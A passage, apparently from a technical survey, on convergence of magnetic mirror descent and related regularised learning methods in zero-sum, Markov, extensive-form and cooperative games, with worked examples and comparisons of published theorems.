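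That inequality fails in simple cases. Suppose each player picks one of two rooms and earns 1 minus the share of players in that room. At equilibrium, each room holds half the players and every policy earns 1/2. A policy that always picks the first room therefore loses nothing against that population, but it is not an equilibrium policy. The inequality holds for the distance to the set of best responses, which is larger than the equilibrium set. Resets still converge in this example because each one moves the shares closer to one half. So the theorem may be true, but a valid proof probably has to keep the term that the 2024 version drops.

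The second theorem, about the inner loop, does not depend on this step. It shows that, for a small enough step size η, each step of mirror descent on the penalised mean-field game multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − αη/2. The largest allowed step size depends on the reference, so it may shrink as the reference approaches the boundary. Isobe and colleagues test the combined method, with a finite inner loop, in experiments but do not prove a theorem about it.

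### Both methods against counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the standard way to solve poker-like games whose full tree fits in memory. It runs a low-regret rule at every decision point, and its average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues compared it with two versions of MMD on the same four poker, dice and board games as before.

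The first version lowered the penalty and the step together, both in proportion to 1/√t, with constants chosen for each game. In Leduc, for example, ηₜ was 1/√t and αₜ was 5/√t. The second version kept α = 1 and η = 0.1 in all four games and let the reference trail behind the policy:

ρ_next ∝ ρ^0.95 · π_next^0.05.

CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, reached the lowest exploitability. Judged by their last policies, both versions of MMD were competitive with ordinary CFR or better. The version with a trailing reference sometimes converged much faster than the one with a falling penalty, even though it used the same settings in every game.

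The running game shows why this can happen. With the same settings, linearising the update with a trailing reference gives a KL distance that shrinks by a factor of 0.958 per step, so it halves about every 16 steps. With a penalty that falls like 1/√t, a + b = 1, which is on the edge of the second condition, and the distance shrinks at best like a power of t. This calculation is local and covers one small matrix game, so it supports the experiments but does not fully explain them.

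In the Diplomacy stage games, Sokota and colleagues kept the step size at η = 0.1 and lowered the penalty as αₜ = 1/(5√t). CFR tended to be ahead early, and MMD tended to catch up in longer runs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this step size exceeds the maximum allowed by the MMD theorem after 64 iterations. In the three of the four games that have mixed equilibria, a constant step size with a vanishing penalty should eventually drive the policies away from equilibrium again. The result is therefore evidence only about the run lengths tested.

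### Do theorems exist for a switched reference?

Holeček and Lisý wrote in September 2026 that they knew of no convergence results for MMD with a switched magnet or an annealed penalty, but some exist for matrix games.

As shown earlier, Abe and colleagues' rule is equivalent to MMD when the penalty and the step use the same divergence and the mirror descent step is below 1/α, although they describe it as essentially different because it perturbs the payoff gradient and not the payoff function. Their theorems only allow step sizes below 1/α, so their rates for squared Euclidean distance are rates for Euclidean MMD with a switched magnet, which appeared in 2024. For KL, their theorem on exact resets and their linear rate for the inner loop also apply to MMD.

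| Variant of KL-based MMD | What is known for matrix games |
|---|---|
| Magnet reset to the exact solution | Converges to one Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games |
| Magnet reset after finitely many steps | Converges in monotone games with a fully mixed equilibrium, if rounds lengthen like log k |
| Magnet trailing the policy at every step | Experiments, and local convergence in the running game |
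| Penalty lowered over time | Rate t^(−1/8) in zero-sum games with payoff-only feedback, for a version with clipped estimates and a minimum probability |

The last row gives Cai and colleagues' 2023 result. Their algorithm is mirror descent with an entropy reward, so it matches MMD with a uniform magnet except for those two safeguards. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* and COMAL, two methods for training language models, also rely on moving the reference.

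The remark is much more accurate for the algorithm that Holeček and Lisý run, which none of the results in the table covers. That algorithm applies the update separately at each decision point of a sequential game, replaces the KL step with PPO's clipped updates, and uses neural networks. The same holds for practical versions of regularised Nash dynamics, whose guarantee assumes that the players follow the idealised dynamics exactly.

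### Methods that need no penalty

With exact payoffs, a prediction step alone can make the last policy converge. In the running game with no penalty and η = 0.5, each PU step multiplies a small KL distance from the Nash equilibrium by 0.77, so the policy converges to the equilibrium itself. Optimistic gradient methods, which predict from past payoffs, have a last-iterate rate of 1/√T in monotone games, and Abe and colleagues cite an accelerated version that reaches 1/T.

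These methods are less robust to noise than a penalty. In the running game, the trial step creates a pull of about 1.44η² per step, and sampling noise adds an error that is also of order η². Their ratio does not depend on η, so a smaller step does not lower the error floor. This agrees with experiments that Abe and colleagues cite, in which optimistic multiplicative weights with noisy payoffs kept orbiting the equilibrium. With a penalty, the pull is 2αη, so the floor shrinks in proportion to η.

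Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid both the penalty and the prediction step. They use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. Let k(a) be the amount by which action a beats the player's average payoff, or zero if it does not. The update is

π_next(a) = π(a) + η[k(a) − π(a) · Σ k],

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. Only actions that beat the average gain weight from the first term, and an action with probability zero can come back, which is impossible under multiplicative weights.

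The proof tracks Γ, half the sum of k(a)², which is zero exactly at Nash equilibria. In continuous time, Γ falls at a rate of at least a constant times Γ^(3/2), so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/time². With step sizes proportional to t^(−2/3), the elapsed time after t steps is of order t^(1/3). This gives the t^(−2/3) rate that Zhang and Stella prove for exact payoffs. Since Γ is a sum of squares, the corresponding rate for exploitability is t^(−1/3).

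Noise leaves a permanent error because the rule cuts off negative values. An overestimated action gains weight, and an equally large underestimate does not cancel the gain. For a player with n actions and payoff noise of standard deviation σ, the theorem bounds the long-run value of Γ by (n − 1)√n · σ/2, and smaller steps do not remove the error. At the equilibrium of the running game, independent Gaussian noise in the two payoffs raises x₁ from 2/5 towards uniform play by an average of 0.11ησ per step. The noise acts like a penalty towards a uniform reference whose strength the user cannot choose.

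The BNN dynamics have no penalty weight or reset interval to tune. Zhang and Stella compared them with a version that uses a penalty and periodic resets, in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that changed continuously over periods of 1,250 or 2,500 iterations. The BNN dynamics stayed closer to the moving equilibrium, while the other version oscillated widely. A reset reference is based on an equilibrium of earlier payoffs, so it can pull the players in the wrong direction once the game has changed.

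## Extending the proof to games played over many states

The contraction proof for MMD relies on a payoff matrix that stays fixed while the players learn. In a game with several stages, the payoff of an action also depends on the players' later policies, which they are still learning.

Most games played over many states fit one of two models. In a Markov game, both players see the current state and choose actions at the same time. The state and the actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which players can have hidden information, as in poker. Each decision point is an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The results below assume perfect recall, which means players never forget what they have seen or done. In both models, a policy gives the action probabilities at every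 decision point. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected payoff from taking action a at decision point s and following the current policies afterwards.

### What breaks

When a game is played over many states, the payoff is no longer concave in a player's own policy. Suppose a player makes two decisions, choosing action A with probability p in the first and q in the second, and wins 1 only by choosing A both times. The expected payoff pq is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1, but 1/4 at the midpoint, where a concave function would be at least 1/2. Both partial derivatives are zero at p = q = 0, so gradient ascent that starts there never leaves, even though the policy has the lowest possible payoff.

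Hidden information can also prevent us from solving a game backwards from its end, as a small bluffing game shows. Two players each put 1 into a pot, and the bettor receives a strong or a weak card with equal probability. With a strong card, the bettor always bets 1 more. With a weak card, the bettor bluffs with probability b and otherwise gives up the pot. The caller sees the bet but not the card, then calls or folds. Calling wins 2 against a weak card and loses 2 against a strong one, while folding loses 1. On average, calling therefore beats folding by (3b − 1)/(1 + b), which is positive only if b is above 1/3. Although the caller moves last, the caller's best policy depends on how often the bettor bluffs, so we can't work it out before considering the bettor's policy.

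### How an error at the last stage reaches the first

Without hidden information, the last stage is an ordinary matrix game. The running game can serve as both stages of a small Markov game. The first stage has the usual payoffs, except that if both players choose their first action, the row player wins 1.8 instead of 2 and the players then play the running game once more. This second stage is worth 1/5 to the row player at its Nash equilibrium, so the total for that outcome is again 2 and the first-stage equilibrium is still x₁ = y₁ = 2/5.

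With α = 1 and uniform references, the regularised equilibrium is (0.489, 0.391) in both stages, to three decimals. In the run below, the players apply the MMD update with η = 1/4 at each stage, using the current action values. The first stage starts exactly at its equilibrium, and at the last stage both players initially choose their first action with probability 0.9.

| Step | Last-stage policies (x₁, y₁) | Last-stage KL distance | Last-stage payoff | First-stage KL distance |
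|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.900, 0.900) | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.905, 0.779) | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.0030 |
| 3 | (0.878, 0.475) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.0090 |
| 6 | (0.715, 0.251) | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | (0.476, 0.264) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.0016 |
| Limit | (0.489, 0.391) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last-stage distance falls at every step, as the MMD theorem guarantees. The first-stage distance rises for three steps because the players initially respond to a payoff of 1.8 + 1.45 = 3.25 instead of the correct value of about 2. A proof that required the distance to shrink at every decision point would fail on this run.

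Adding an error term repairs the proof. Let E be the largest error in any first-stage action value. Repeating the MMD proof with this error, and using Young's inequality once more, gives

(1 + ηα/2) KL(z*‖z⁺) ≤ KL(z*‖z) + 2ηE²/α

for the first stage. As the last stage converges, E tends to zero, and so does the first-stage distance. The same argument then applies to the stage before, and so on back to the start. Updating every state separately therefore converges in any zero-sum Markov game with a fixed number of stages, provided that the action values are exact and η is at most α/L² at every state.

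The inequality also bounds the effect of an error that never disappears. A constant error E leaves a first-stage KL distance of at most 4E²/α², so halving the error at the last stage cuts this bound to a quarter.

In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Two-Player Games* (2026), Ota, Osa and colleagues use backward induction to prove that KLENT converges in two-player zero-sum games of bounded length. KLENT combines a KL penalty towards the current policy with an entropy reward. They tested it on a counting game with seven states and two actions in each. After 100 episodes, the policies near the end of the game had converged further than those near the start, and after 2,000 episodes all of them matched the predicted equilibrium.

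### Markov games with no last stage

Many Markov games can continue forever, with payoffs discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. These games have no last stage to start from, but discounting makes it possible to find their values by iteration. Each round starts with a guess V(s) for the value of every state and solves the penalised matrix game at each state with payoffs r + γ·(expected V of the next state). The value of the solved game becomes the new guess for that state. Changing every entry of a matrix by at most e changes the value of its penalised game by at most e, so each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. Cen, Wei and Chi use this procedure, solving the matrix games in an inner loop with their prediction methods.

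A single loop is possible if the values change slowly. After each policy update, the players set

V_next(s) = (1 − β)V(s) + β · (penalised payoff of the current policies at s).

The matrix games then change by an amount of order β per step, and the policies approach the current equilibria at a rate that does not depend on β. If β is small enough compared with that rate times 1 − γ, the policies stay close to these equilibria as they move. The error in V is multiplied by about 1 − β(1 − γ) at each step. As V settles, the equilibria move less, so the policies' distance from them also vanishes, and both errors converge to zero at a linear rate.

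### Learning from recorded games

Backward induction also works offline. In games with H stages, Chen and colleagues use n recorded games and start from the last stage, fitting the action values by least squares to the recorded payoff plus the estimated value of the next state. The players then take T steps in the fitted matrix game at each state, with the step size 2/(α(t + 2)) described earlier. If ρ_min is the smallest positive probability in the references, the KL distance to the equilibrium of the fitted game is at most

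36H²(1 + α log(1/ρ_min))² / (α²(T + 1)).

Chen and colleagues' theorem, which gives the 1/n error term mentioned earlier, requires the records to cover every situation that can arise when one player keeps to the equilibrium policy and the other deviates in any way. Methods without a penalty have an error of order 1/√n. With the penalty, an error E in the action values moves the equilibrium policies at a state by at most 2E/α, and near the equilibrium the loss grows with the square of that movement. The loss therefore falls like 1/n, as the squared error of a least-squares fit does.

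The theorem has a further condition that is much more restrictive than it looks. In the notation used here, it is equivalent to

1/α + log(1/ρ_min) ≤ 1/(4H²).

The right side of the condition is never above 0.25. If either reference policy mixes two actions in even one state, ρ_min is at most 1/2, so the logarithm on the left side is at least 0.69 and the condition fails. The condition can therefore hold only if both reference policies are deterministic, but then the KL penalty forces the players to copy them and there is nothing to learn. The bound for the step schedule does not need this condition, but the 1/n rate for games with several stages still needs a proof that does not assume it.

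Even a valid 1/n rate would not reduce the number of recorded games needed to learn a Nash equilibrium. The leading term of the bound is proportional to 1/(αn), and reducing the penalty's bias to ε requires α of order ε. The number of games needed is then of order 1/ε², as it is without a penalty.

### The sequence form and dilated entropy

For games with hidden information, a change of variables restores the matrix-game proof. Instead of the probability of each action at a decision point, the player tracks the probability of choosing the whole sequence of its own actions up to that point:

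μ(s, a) = μ(parent of s) · π(a|s),

where the parent of s is the player's last action before s, and μ of an empty sequence is 1. The constraints on μ are linear, because the entries at each decision point sum to the entry of its parent. In the example with two decisions, the awkward payoff pq becomes a single entry of μ. For two players, the expected payoff is μ₁ᵀRμ₂ with a fixed matrix R, so F is monotone just as it is in a matrix game.

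The penalty has to fit the new variables. Dilated entropy takes the negative entropy at each decision point and weights it by the probability that the player's own actions lead there:

ψ(μ) = Σₛ μ(parent of s) Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The Bregman divergence of ψ between two policies is Σₛ μ(parent of s) · KL(πₛ‖π′ₛ), where the weights μ come from the first policy. Sokota and colleagues show that ψ is strongly convex and that the regularised equilibrium stays in the interior. The contraction proof therefore applies unchanged, with the same factor 1/(1 + ηα) per step. This was the first linear convergence rate to quantal response equilibria in extensive-form games using only payoff gradients.

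A player can compute the update by working from its last decisions back to its first. At each decision point, the maximiser has the same exponential form as in a matrix game, and the maximum, τ log Z, is added to the payoff of the action that led there.

The sequence form has two drawbacks in large games. It needs an entry for every sequence, and its payoffs are weighted by the probability r of the chance and opponent moves that lead to the decision point. At a player's last decision, the equilibrium policy is therefore proportional to ρ · exp(rQ/α), so the effective penalty weight is α/r, which is a hundred times α when r = 0.01.

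### The version that practitioners run

In practice, learners usually apply the MMD update separately at each decision point, using the action value Q instead of the weighted payoff rQ. They can estimate Q by averaging the payoffs of sampled games, and a neural network can output the action probabilities at one decision point without listing sequences.

With a uniform reference, each fixed point of this rule satisfies π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α) at every decision point. This makes it an agent quantal response equilibrium, which treats each decision point as a separate player. It generally differs from the equilibrium of the sequence-form method. In the bluffing game at α = 1, the agent equilibrium has b = 0.55 and c = 0.60, while the sequence-form equilibrium has b = 0.53 and c = 0.57. The Nash equilibrium has b = 1/3 and c = 2/3.

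Both targets approach Nash play as α falls. For the agent version, a deviating player can gain at most α log(1/ρ_min) per decision. To bound the exploitability, we take the largest number of decisions each player can face in one game, add these numbers over the players, and multiply the sum by α log(1/ρ_min).

| | Sequence-form MMD | Per-decision MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs used | rQ | Q |
| Target with entropy regularisation | Normal-form quantal response equilibrium | Agent quantal response equilibrium |
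| Convergence with hidden information | Proved, at a linear rate | Observed in four small games |

For the per-decision rule, Sokota and colleagues offer only the experiments described earlier. They note that related work had proved a linear rate in continuous time using weighted payoffs, but that neither work covers discrete steps on action values. The per-decision method still had no proof for such games in a comparison that Kalogiannis and Farina published in 2025 in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*.

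The bluffing game shows where the standard proof fails. Bluffing beats giving up by 2 − 3c, and calling beats folding by (3b − 1)/(1 + b). For two pairs of policies (b, c) and (b′, c′), the left side of the monotonicity inequality is

(b − b′)(c − c′) · [3 − 4/((1 + b)(1 + b′))].

This can be negative, for example −0.83 when b = 1, c = 0, b′ = 1/2 and c′ = 1. The sequence form would multiply the caller's payoffs by (1 + b)/2 and the bettor's by 1/2, and the two players' terms would then cancel exactly. Dividing by the probability of reaching each decision prevents this cancellation.

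A strong penalty can make up for the loss. In this game the bracket lies between −1 and 2, so the KL terms outweigh it whenever α is above 1/4, and a contraction proof then works, though with a weaker pull towards the equilibrium. For smaller α this proof fails, but the policies may still converge. In continuous time they converge in this game for every α > 0, because the equations for the two log-odds shrink areas at the rate 2α, which rules out cycles, and there is only one equilibrium. That argument works only in two dimensions, so it does not extend to poker.

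### Policy gradients with enough exploration

A third approach keeps the non-concave objective and relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which bounds a player's shortfall from its best response by a constant times the squared length of its gradient. A small gradient then guarantees a nearly optimal response, even though the payoff is not concave. The condition fails in the example with payoff pq, where the gradient vanishes at p = q = 0 because the player never reaches the second decision, but exploration removes such points.

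An earlier result of this kind covers discounted Markov games. In 2022, Zeng, Doan and Romberg, in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analysed players who take turns to adjust their logits by gradient steps, with an entropy reward of weight α. They assume that the game can start in every state, with probability at least ρ₀ > 0, and that every action has probability at least c at the regularised equilibrium for every α. They prove a PŁ-type condition whose constant depends on the smallest action probability. If the initial error is small compared with α, a weighted sum of the two players' errors shrinks at each step by the factor

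1 − (1 − γ)sαρ₀²c²/(32|S|),

where s is the slower player's step size and |S| the number of states. The slower player's step must be smaller than the other's by a factor of order α², so that the faster player stays close to a best response.

The initial condition holds if α starts large enough. Zeng and colleagues then lower α during learning and prove that the last policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game at a rate of k^(−1/3) after k steps. The previous analysis of gradient descent-ascent in these games covered only averages, and Zeng and colleagues estimate that its rate is worse than k^(−1/10.5).

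The assumption about c is strong. As α tends to zero, the regularised equilibria approach Nash equilibria, so c can exist only if the game has a Nash equilibrium that uses every action in every state. A game whose only Nash equilibrium is pure violates the assumption.

Kalogiannis and Farina avoid this assumption by controlling the probabilities directly, and their theorems cover hidden information. They consider two-player zero-sum extensive-form games with perfect recall and impose two rules on the players:

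- Every action has probability at least ν at every information set.
- At the start of each game, each player decides with probability κ to explore. An exploring player picks one of its information sets at random, plays the actions that lead towards it, and then returns to its usual policy.

The second rule ensures that each player's own actions lead to each of its |S| information sets with probability at least κ/|S|. The minimum probability ν alone would guarantee a probability of only about ν^D in a tree of depth D.

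Their proof derives a PŁ condition in the policy from strong concavity in the sequence-form strategy μ. The regulariser is dilated entropy, with the term for each decision point also multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach it. Players can therefore estimate the regulariser from sampled games without importance weights. With suitable weights on the decision points, it makes the payoff strongly concave in μ. Converting μ back to a policy means dividing by the probability of the parent sequence. Exploration keeps that probability away from zero, so the conversion is Lipschitz with a constant of order |S|√A/κ for A actions. The PŁ condition then follows by the chain rule.

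The players again take turns, one much more slowly than the other. Let x be the slow player's policy, y the fast player's, and f(x, y) the penalised payoff, which the slow player minimises. With Φ(x) the maximum of f over y, the proof tracks

[Φ(x) − min Φ] + (1/10)[Φ(x) − f(x, y)].

The first bracket is the slow player's distance from its optimal value, and the second is the fast player's shortfall from a best response. The sum shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor that depends on the sampling noise. Large batches of sampled games lower the floor.

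The resulting theorem guarantees that the last policies form, in expectation, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. It covers gradient steps on the probabilities, gradient steps on the logits, and natural policy gradient. Exploration (κ), the minimum probability (ν) and the penalty (α) all bias the result, so all three parameters must shrink in proportion to ε, which makes the polynomial's exponents large.

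| Update | Steps needed, as a power of 1/ε |
|---|---|
| Gradient on probabilities | 12 |
| Gradient on logits | 18 |
| Natural policy gradient | 11 in the theorem, 24 in its proof |

Halving the error thus multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 4,000 for the first method and 260,000 for the second. For natural policy gradient, the calculation at the end of the proof supports only an exponent of 24, or a factor of about 17 million. Kalogiannis and Farina describe their analysis as loose in places and expect better rates.

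Natural policy gradient is the closest of the three to what practitioners run. Its update at each information set is mirror descent on penalised action values, which is MMD with a uniform reference, apart from a projection that enforces the minimum probability. The theorem does not cover the usual practice because it requires alternating updates at very different speeds and the special exploration rule. Kalogiannis and Farina tested natural policy gradient, including versions with a falling penalty and a moving reference, on the same four games as Sokota and colleagues. Exploitability fell over time, and the results compared well with those of CFR and MMD.

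## Cooperative, general-sum and non-concave games

The convergence proofs so far need monotonicity, at least between the current policies and the equilibrium. Games in which the players' interests partly agree usually violate it. One example is the earlier matching game, in which both players receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. For two pairs of policies z and z′, the left side of the monotonicity inequality is

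−4(x₁ − x₁′)(y₁ − y₁′),

which is negative whenever both players shift probability towards the same action. A proof for such a game has to track something other than the distance to an equilibrium.

### A common function that rises at every step

A potential game has a function Φ of the joint policy such that, when one player alone changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The simplest case is a cooperative game, in which all players receive the same payoff and Φ equals that payoff.

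With a KL penalty, the function to track is the penalised potential

P(z) = Φ(z) − α Σᵢ KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ).

By the identity behind the MMD update, a player who takes one step while the others stand still raises P by

(1/η) KL(π_next‖π) + (α + 1/η) KL(π‖π_next).

When two players with common payoff xᵀAy update simultaneously, P also changes by a cross term, (x_next − x)ᵀA(y_next − y). This term can be negative, but by Pinsker's inequality its absolute value is at most L/2 times the sum of the two divergences between the old and new joint policies. So if η is below 2/L, P increases at every step until the policies stop changing.

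This step-size limit does not shrink with α, unlike the limit α/L² for monotone games. Subtracting 1/2 from the payoffs of the matching game gives L = 1/2, so any η below 4 works. Larger steps can fail. With α = 0 and η = 5, players who start at x₁ = 0.855 and y₁ = 0.145 swap policies at every step forever, and their actions mismatch most of the time.

Since P is bounded above, its increases have a finite sum and the steps tend to zero. The earlier bound on log-ratios keeps the policies away from the boundary of the simplex, so every limit point is a fully mixed fixed point and therefore a regularised equilibrium. By the compactness lemma, the distance to the set of regularised equilibria tends to zero. If these equilibria are isolated, the last iterate converges to one of them because the steps tend to zero. The argument does not give a convergence rate.

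Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, prove a similar increase for N players in games with many states. All players update simultaneously by multiplicative weights on their action values, with no penalty pulling them towards a reference. The largest safe step size shrinks like 1/√N, whereas their limit for Euclidean steps shrinks as the total number of actions grows. They prove that the largest gain available to any player, averaged over all T steps, falls like 1/√T, so the guarantee applies to the best iterate or a random one.

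The rate also assumes that the fixed points of the update are isolated. A copied action, as in the earlier example, violates this assumption. Alatur and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the policies converge to a fixed point under the same assumption, but without a rate. They list a last-iterate guarantee as an open problem.

### Trust-region learning for teams

Simultaneous steps can also hurt a team even when each player's own step looks safe. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players draw numbers from normal distributions with unit variance, and both receive the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, and each step is limited to a KL divergence of 0.5, which lets a player's mean move by at most 1. If both players move at once, the means become 0.75 and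 −0.75, and the expected payoff falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If the second player moves after the first, the means become 0.75 and 1.25, and the expected payoff rises to 0.94.

Their method therefore updates the players one after another, in a random order. Each player maximises its expected advantage, which is how much better its actions are than the current average, given the updates already made. It subtracts C times the largest KL divergence, over all states, from its old policy to its new one. With

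C = 4γ · (largest absolute advantage)/(1 − γ)²,

the team's return rises by at least the sum of the players' penalised advantages. A player can always contribute zero by keeping its policy, so the return never falls.

Kuba and colleagues use this to prove that every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. Slightly rearranged, the proof has four steps.

1. The return never falls and has an upper bound, so it converges.
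2. Every action has probability at least some ν > 0, by assumption. The policy space is therefore compact, and the policies have at least one limit point π̄.
3. Suppose some player could achieve a positive penalised advantage at π̄. By continuity, it could gain at least a fixed amount at every policy close to π̄. The policies come close to π̄ infinitely often, and each time this player has a fixed chance of moving first. The return would then rise by that amount infinitely often, which is impossible.
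4. So no player can gain at π̄ once it pays the penalty. The expected advantage is linear in a player's policy at each state, while the KL penalty is zero to first order at π̄. If a better policy existed, a small move towards it would gain more than it cost. No better policy exists, so π̄ is an equilibrium.

The fourth step, like the second, depends on the minimum probability ν. From the pure policy (1, 0), moving a small probability ε to the second action gives a KL divergence of about ε, so the penalty is no longer negligible and can block a move that would raise the player's payoff. The equilibrium also holds only among policies that give every action at least probability ν. In the matching game with ν = 0.01, each player could gain about 0.01 by dropping the second action entirely.

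This KL term measures distance from the previous policy, not from a fixed reference, so it causes no bias but also does not help select an equilibrium. By the compactness lemma, the policies approach the equilibrium set, which may contain bad equilibria. For example, if both players of the matching game start with uniform policies, no action has an advantage for either player, so the policies stay uniform and the return is 1/2 instead of nearly 1.

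The theorem covers exact updates with the full constant C. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, C is 39,600, so the steps are tiny. In the versions they train, Kuba and colleagues replace the penalty with either a limit on the average divergence or clipping.

### Games that are almost potential games

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* allows a player's payoff and the potential to change by slightly different amounts when that player switches policy. The largest difference between the two changes is the paper's α, which we write as δ because α is our penalty weight. If a joint policy's potential Φ is within ε of the maximum, no player can gain more than ε + 2δ by switching alone.

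The paper fits a payoff model to n recorded rounds and runs the MMD update for T steps in the model. With m players, its bound on the expected exploitability in the penalised game has three terms:

- an optimisation error of order m^(3/2)/√T;
- a bias of mδ;
- a statistical error of order m · exp((m − 1)/α)/(αn), times a constant for how well the records cover single-player departures from the reference.

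The bound applies to a policy drawn at random from the T steps, so it is not a last-iterate result. The statistical error falls as 1/n, but its constant includes an exponential factor that grows very fast as the penalty α shrinks. At α = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for two players and 490 million for three.

Every finite game satisfies the definition for some δ, but the bound can be too loose to be informative. In the running zero-sum game, the four pure policy pairs form a cycle in which one player switches at each step. The switching players' payoff changes add up to 10 in absolute value, while the changes in any Φ must cancel over the cycle. The payoff change and the change in Φ therefore differ by at least 2.5 on some step, and a constant Φ adjusted by linear terms attains δ = 2.5. The bias is then 5, although exploitability in this game never exceeds 3. The theorem is useful only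 for games close to a potential game, such as a team whose members have slightly different goals.

A second theorem in the same paper has no bias term and applies when players can compute an exact regularised equilibrium of the fitted game. Players therefore need the potential structure to find the equilibrium, but not to transfer it from the fitted game to the real one.

### A penalty large enough for a single equilibrium

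A large enough penalty restores the contraction proof in any finite game. The payoff gradients of a finite game are Lipschitz, so for some constant L_c ≥ 0,

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ −L_c‖z − z′‖².

A field that satisfies this inequality is hypomonotone. The penalty adds at least α‖z − z′‖² to the left side. When α > L_c, the penalised game is therefore strongly monotone and its regularised equilibrium is unique. *DICE* states this criterion for teams of language models.

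The equilibrium also attracts the policies. In the one-step proof for MMD, the term −L_c‖z⁺ − z*‖² uses up at most L_c of each KL term that the penalty contributes. The result is the original theorem with α replaced by α − L_c: if η ≤ (α − L_c)/L², then

KL(z*‖zₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(z*‖zₜ)/(1 + η(α − L_c)).

For two players with two actions each, L_c = |k₁ + k₂|/8, where k₁ is the change in the row player's payoff difference between its actions as y₁ goes from 0 to 1, and k₂ is the change in the column player's as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. In the running game, k₁ = 5 and k₂ = −5, so L_c = 0. In the matching game, both are 2, so L_c = 1/2. Two-player zero-sum matrix games always have L_c = 0. *DICE* describes L_c = 0 as the fully cooperative case, but the matching game is fully cooperative and has L_c = 1/2.

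With α = 1 in the matching game, the theorem allows η = 2 and guarantees that the KL distance at least halves at every step. Near the equilibrium, the distance is actually multiplied by about 0.44 per step. With a uniform reference, the threshold of α = 1/2 is exact, because two more equilibria appear as soon as α falls below it. When α is above 1/2, the players match only half the time at equilibrium.

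### Which equilibrium the players reach below the threshold

Now let both players receive 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Here k₁ = k₂ = 3, so L_c = 3/4. The regularised equilibrium is unique for every reference when α is above 3/4, but for any smaller α some reference produces several equilibria. With a uniform reference, extra equilibria appear only when α is below about 0.32.

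The table shows where MMD leads at α = 1/4, using small steps and identical players. Each probability is that of the first action.

| Reference | Start | Limit | Common payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9997 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.9995 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

The first two runs share a reference and differ only in the start. The next two start at their references, and a small change in the reference halves the payoff. In the last run the better convention is no longer an equilibrium of the penalised game, so play does not converge to it even from a nearby start. This happens when both references give the first action a probability below about 0.01. If both give it more than about 0.65, only the better equilibrium remains.

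Starting above the threshold and lowering α slowly does not guarantee a good limit either. In the stag hunt, each player receives 2 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting it alone, and 1.5 for hunting a hare. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, hunting a hare earns 0.5 more on average than hunting the stag. With uniform references, each player therefore hunts a hare more than half the time at the initial regularised equilibrium. This remains true as α falls, and in the limit both players always hunt hares, receiving 1.5 each instead of 2.

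*DICE* shows that repeatedly choosing the worse of two equilibria makes total regret grow linearly with time. Under the paper's uniqueness and convergence conditions, total regret stays bounded. But the paper measures that regret against the selected equilibrium, so the bound does not guarantee that this equilibrium is a good one for the team.

### Weaker conditions in games with several players

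The hypomonotone condition can hold with a smaller constant in one region of a game than in the whole game. Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*, use this local form for games with any number of players, hidden information and many states. Each player keeps a score y for every action and follows

dy/dt = v − y, with π ∝ ρ · exp(y/α),

where v is the action's current advantage. In a matrix game this is the differential equation given earlier for the penalised running game, apart from the speed of time. They prove that the policies converge at a linear rate to a rest point inside any region where the hypomonotonicity constant is below α.

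In the earlier bluffing game, with separate updates at each decision point, the constant is 1/4, so the proof holds again when the penalty is above 1/4. The local form does not help in a two-player matrix game, because F is linear and the constant is the same in every region. In the matching game at α = 1/4, for instance, the theorem does not cover the equilibrium at (0.98, 0.98), although policies that start nearby converge to it.

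Lu and colleagues also reset the reference to each successive rest point, and prove that a limit of these rest points is an exact Nash equilibrium. This matches the earlier argument about resets, which did not need monotonicity. Monotonicity was needed separately, to prove that the references converge, and a hypomonotone game can lack such a proof. The experiments by Lu and colleagues use discrete steps, which their continuous-time theorem does not cover. The method converged at a nearly exponential rate in matrix games and did better than moving-reference MMD and regularised Nash dynamics in multiplayer sequential games.

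*DICE* uses a global condition and models a team as a discounted game in which each agent has private information and all agents see a shared public record. Its penalty weights can differ between agents and situations, but the smallest must exceed L_c. The linear rate also requires the minimum action probability mentioned earlier and a Lipschitz condition on the penalised gradient field. In a game with many states, the policies change how often each agent incurs its penalty, so L_c must also account for this.

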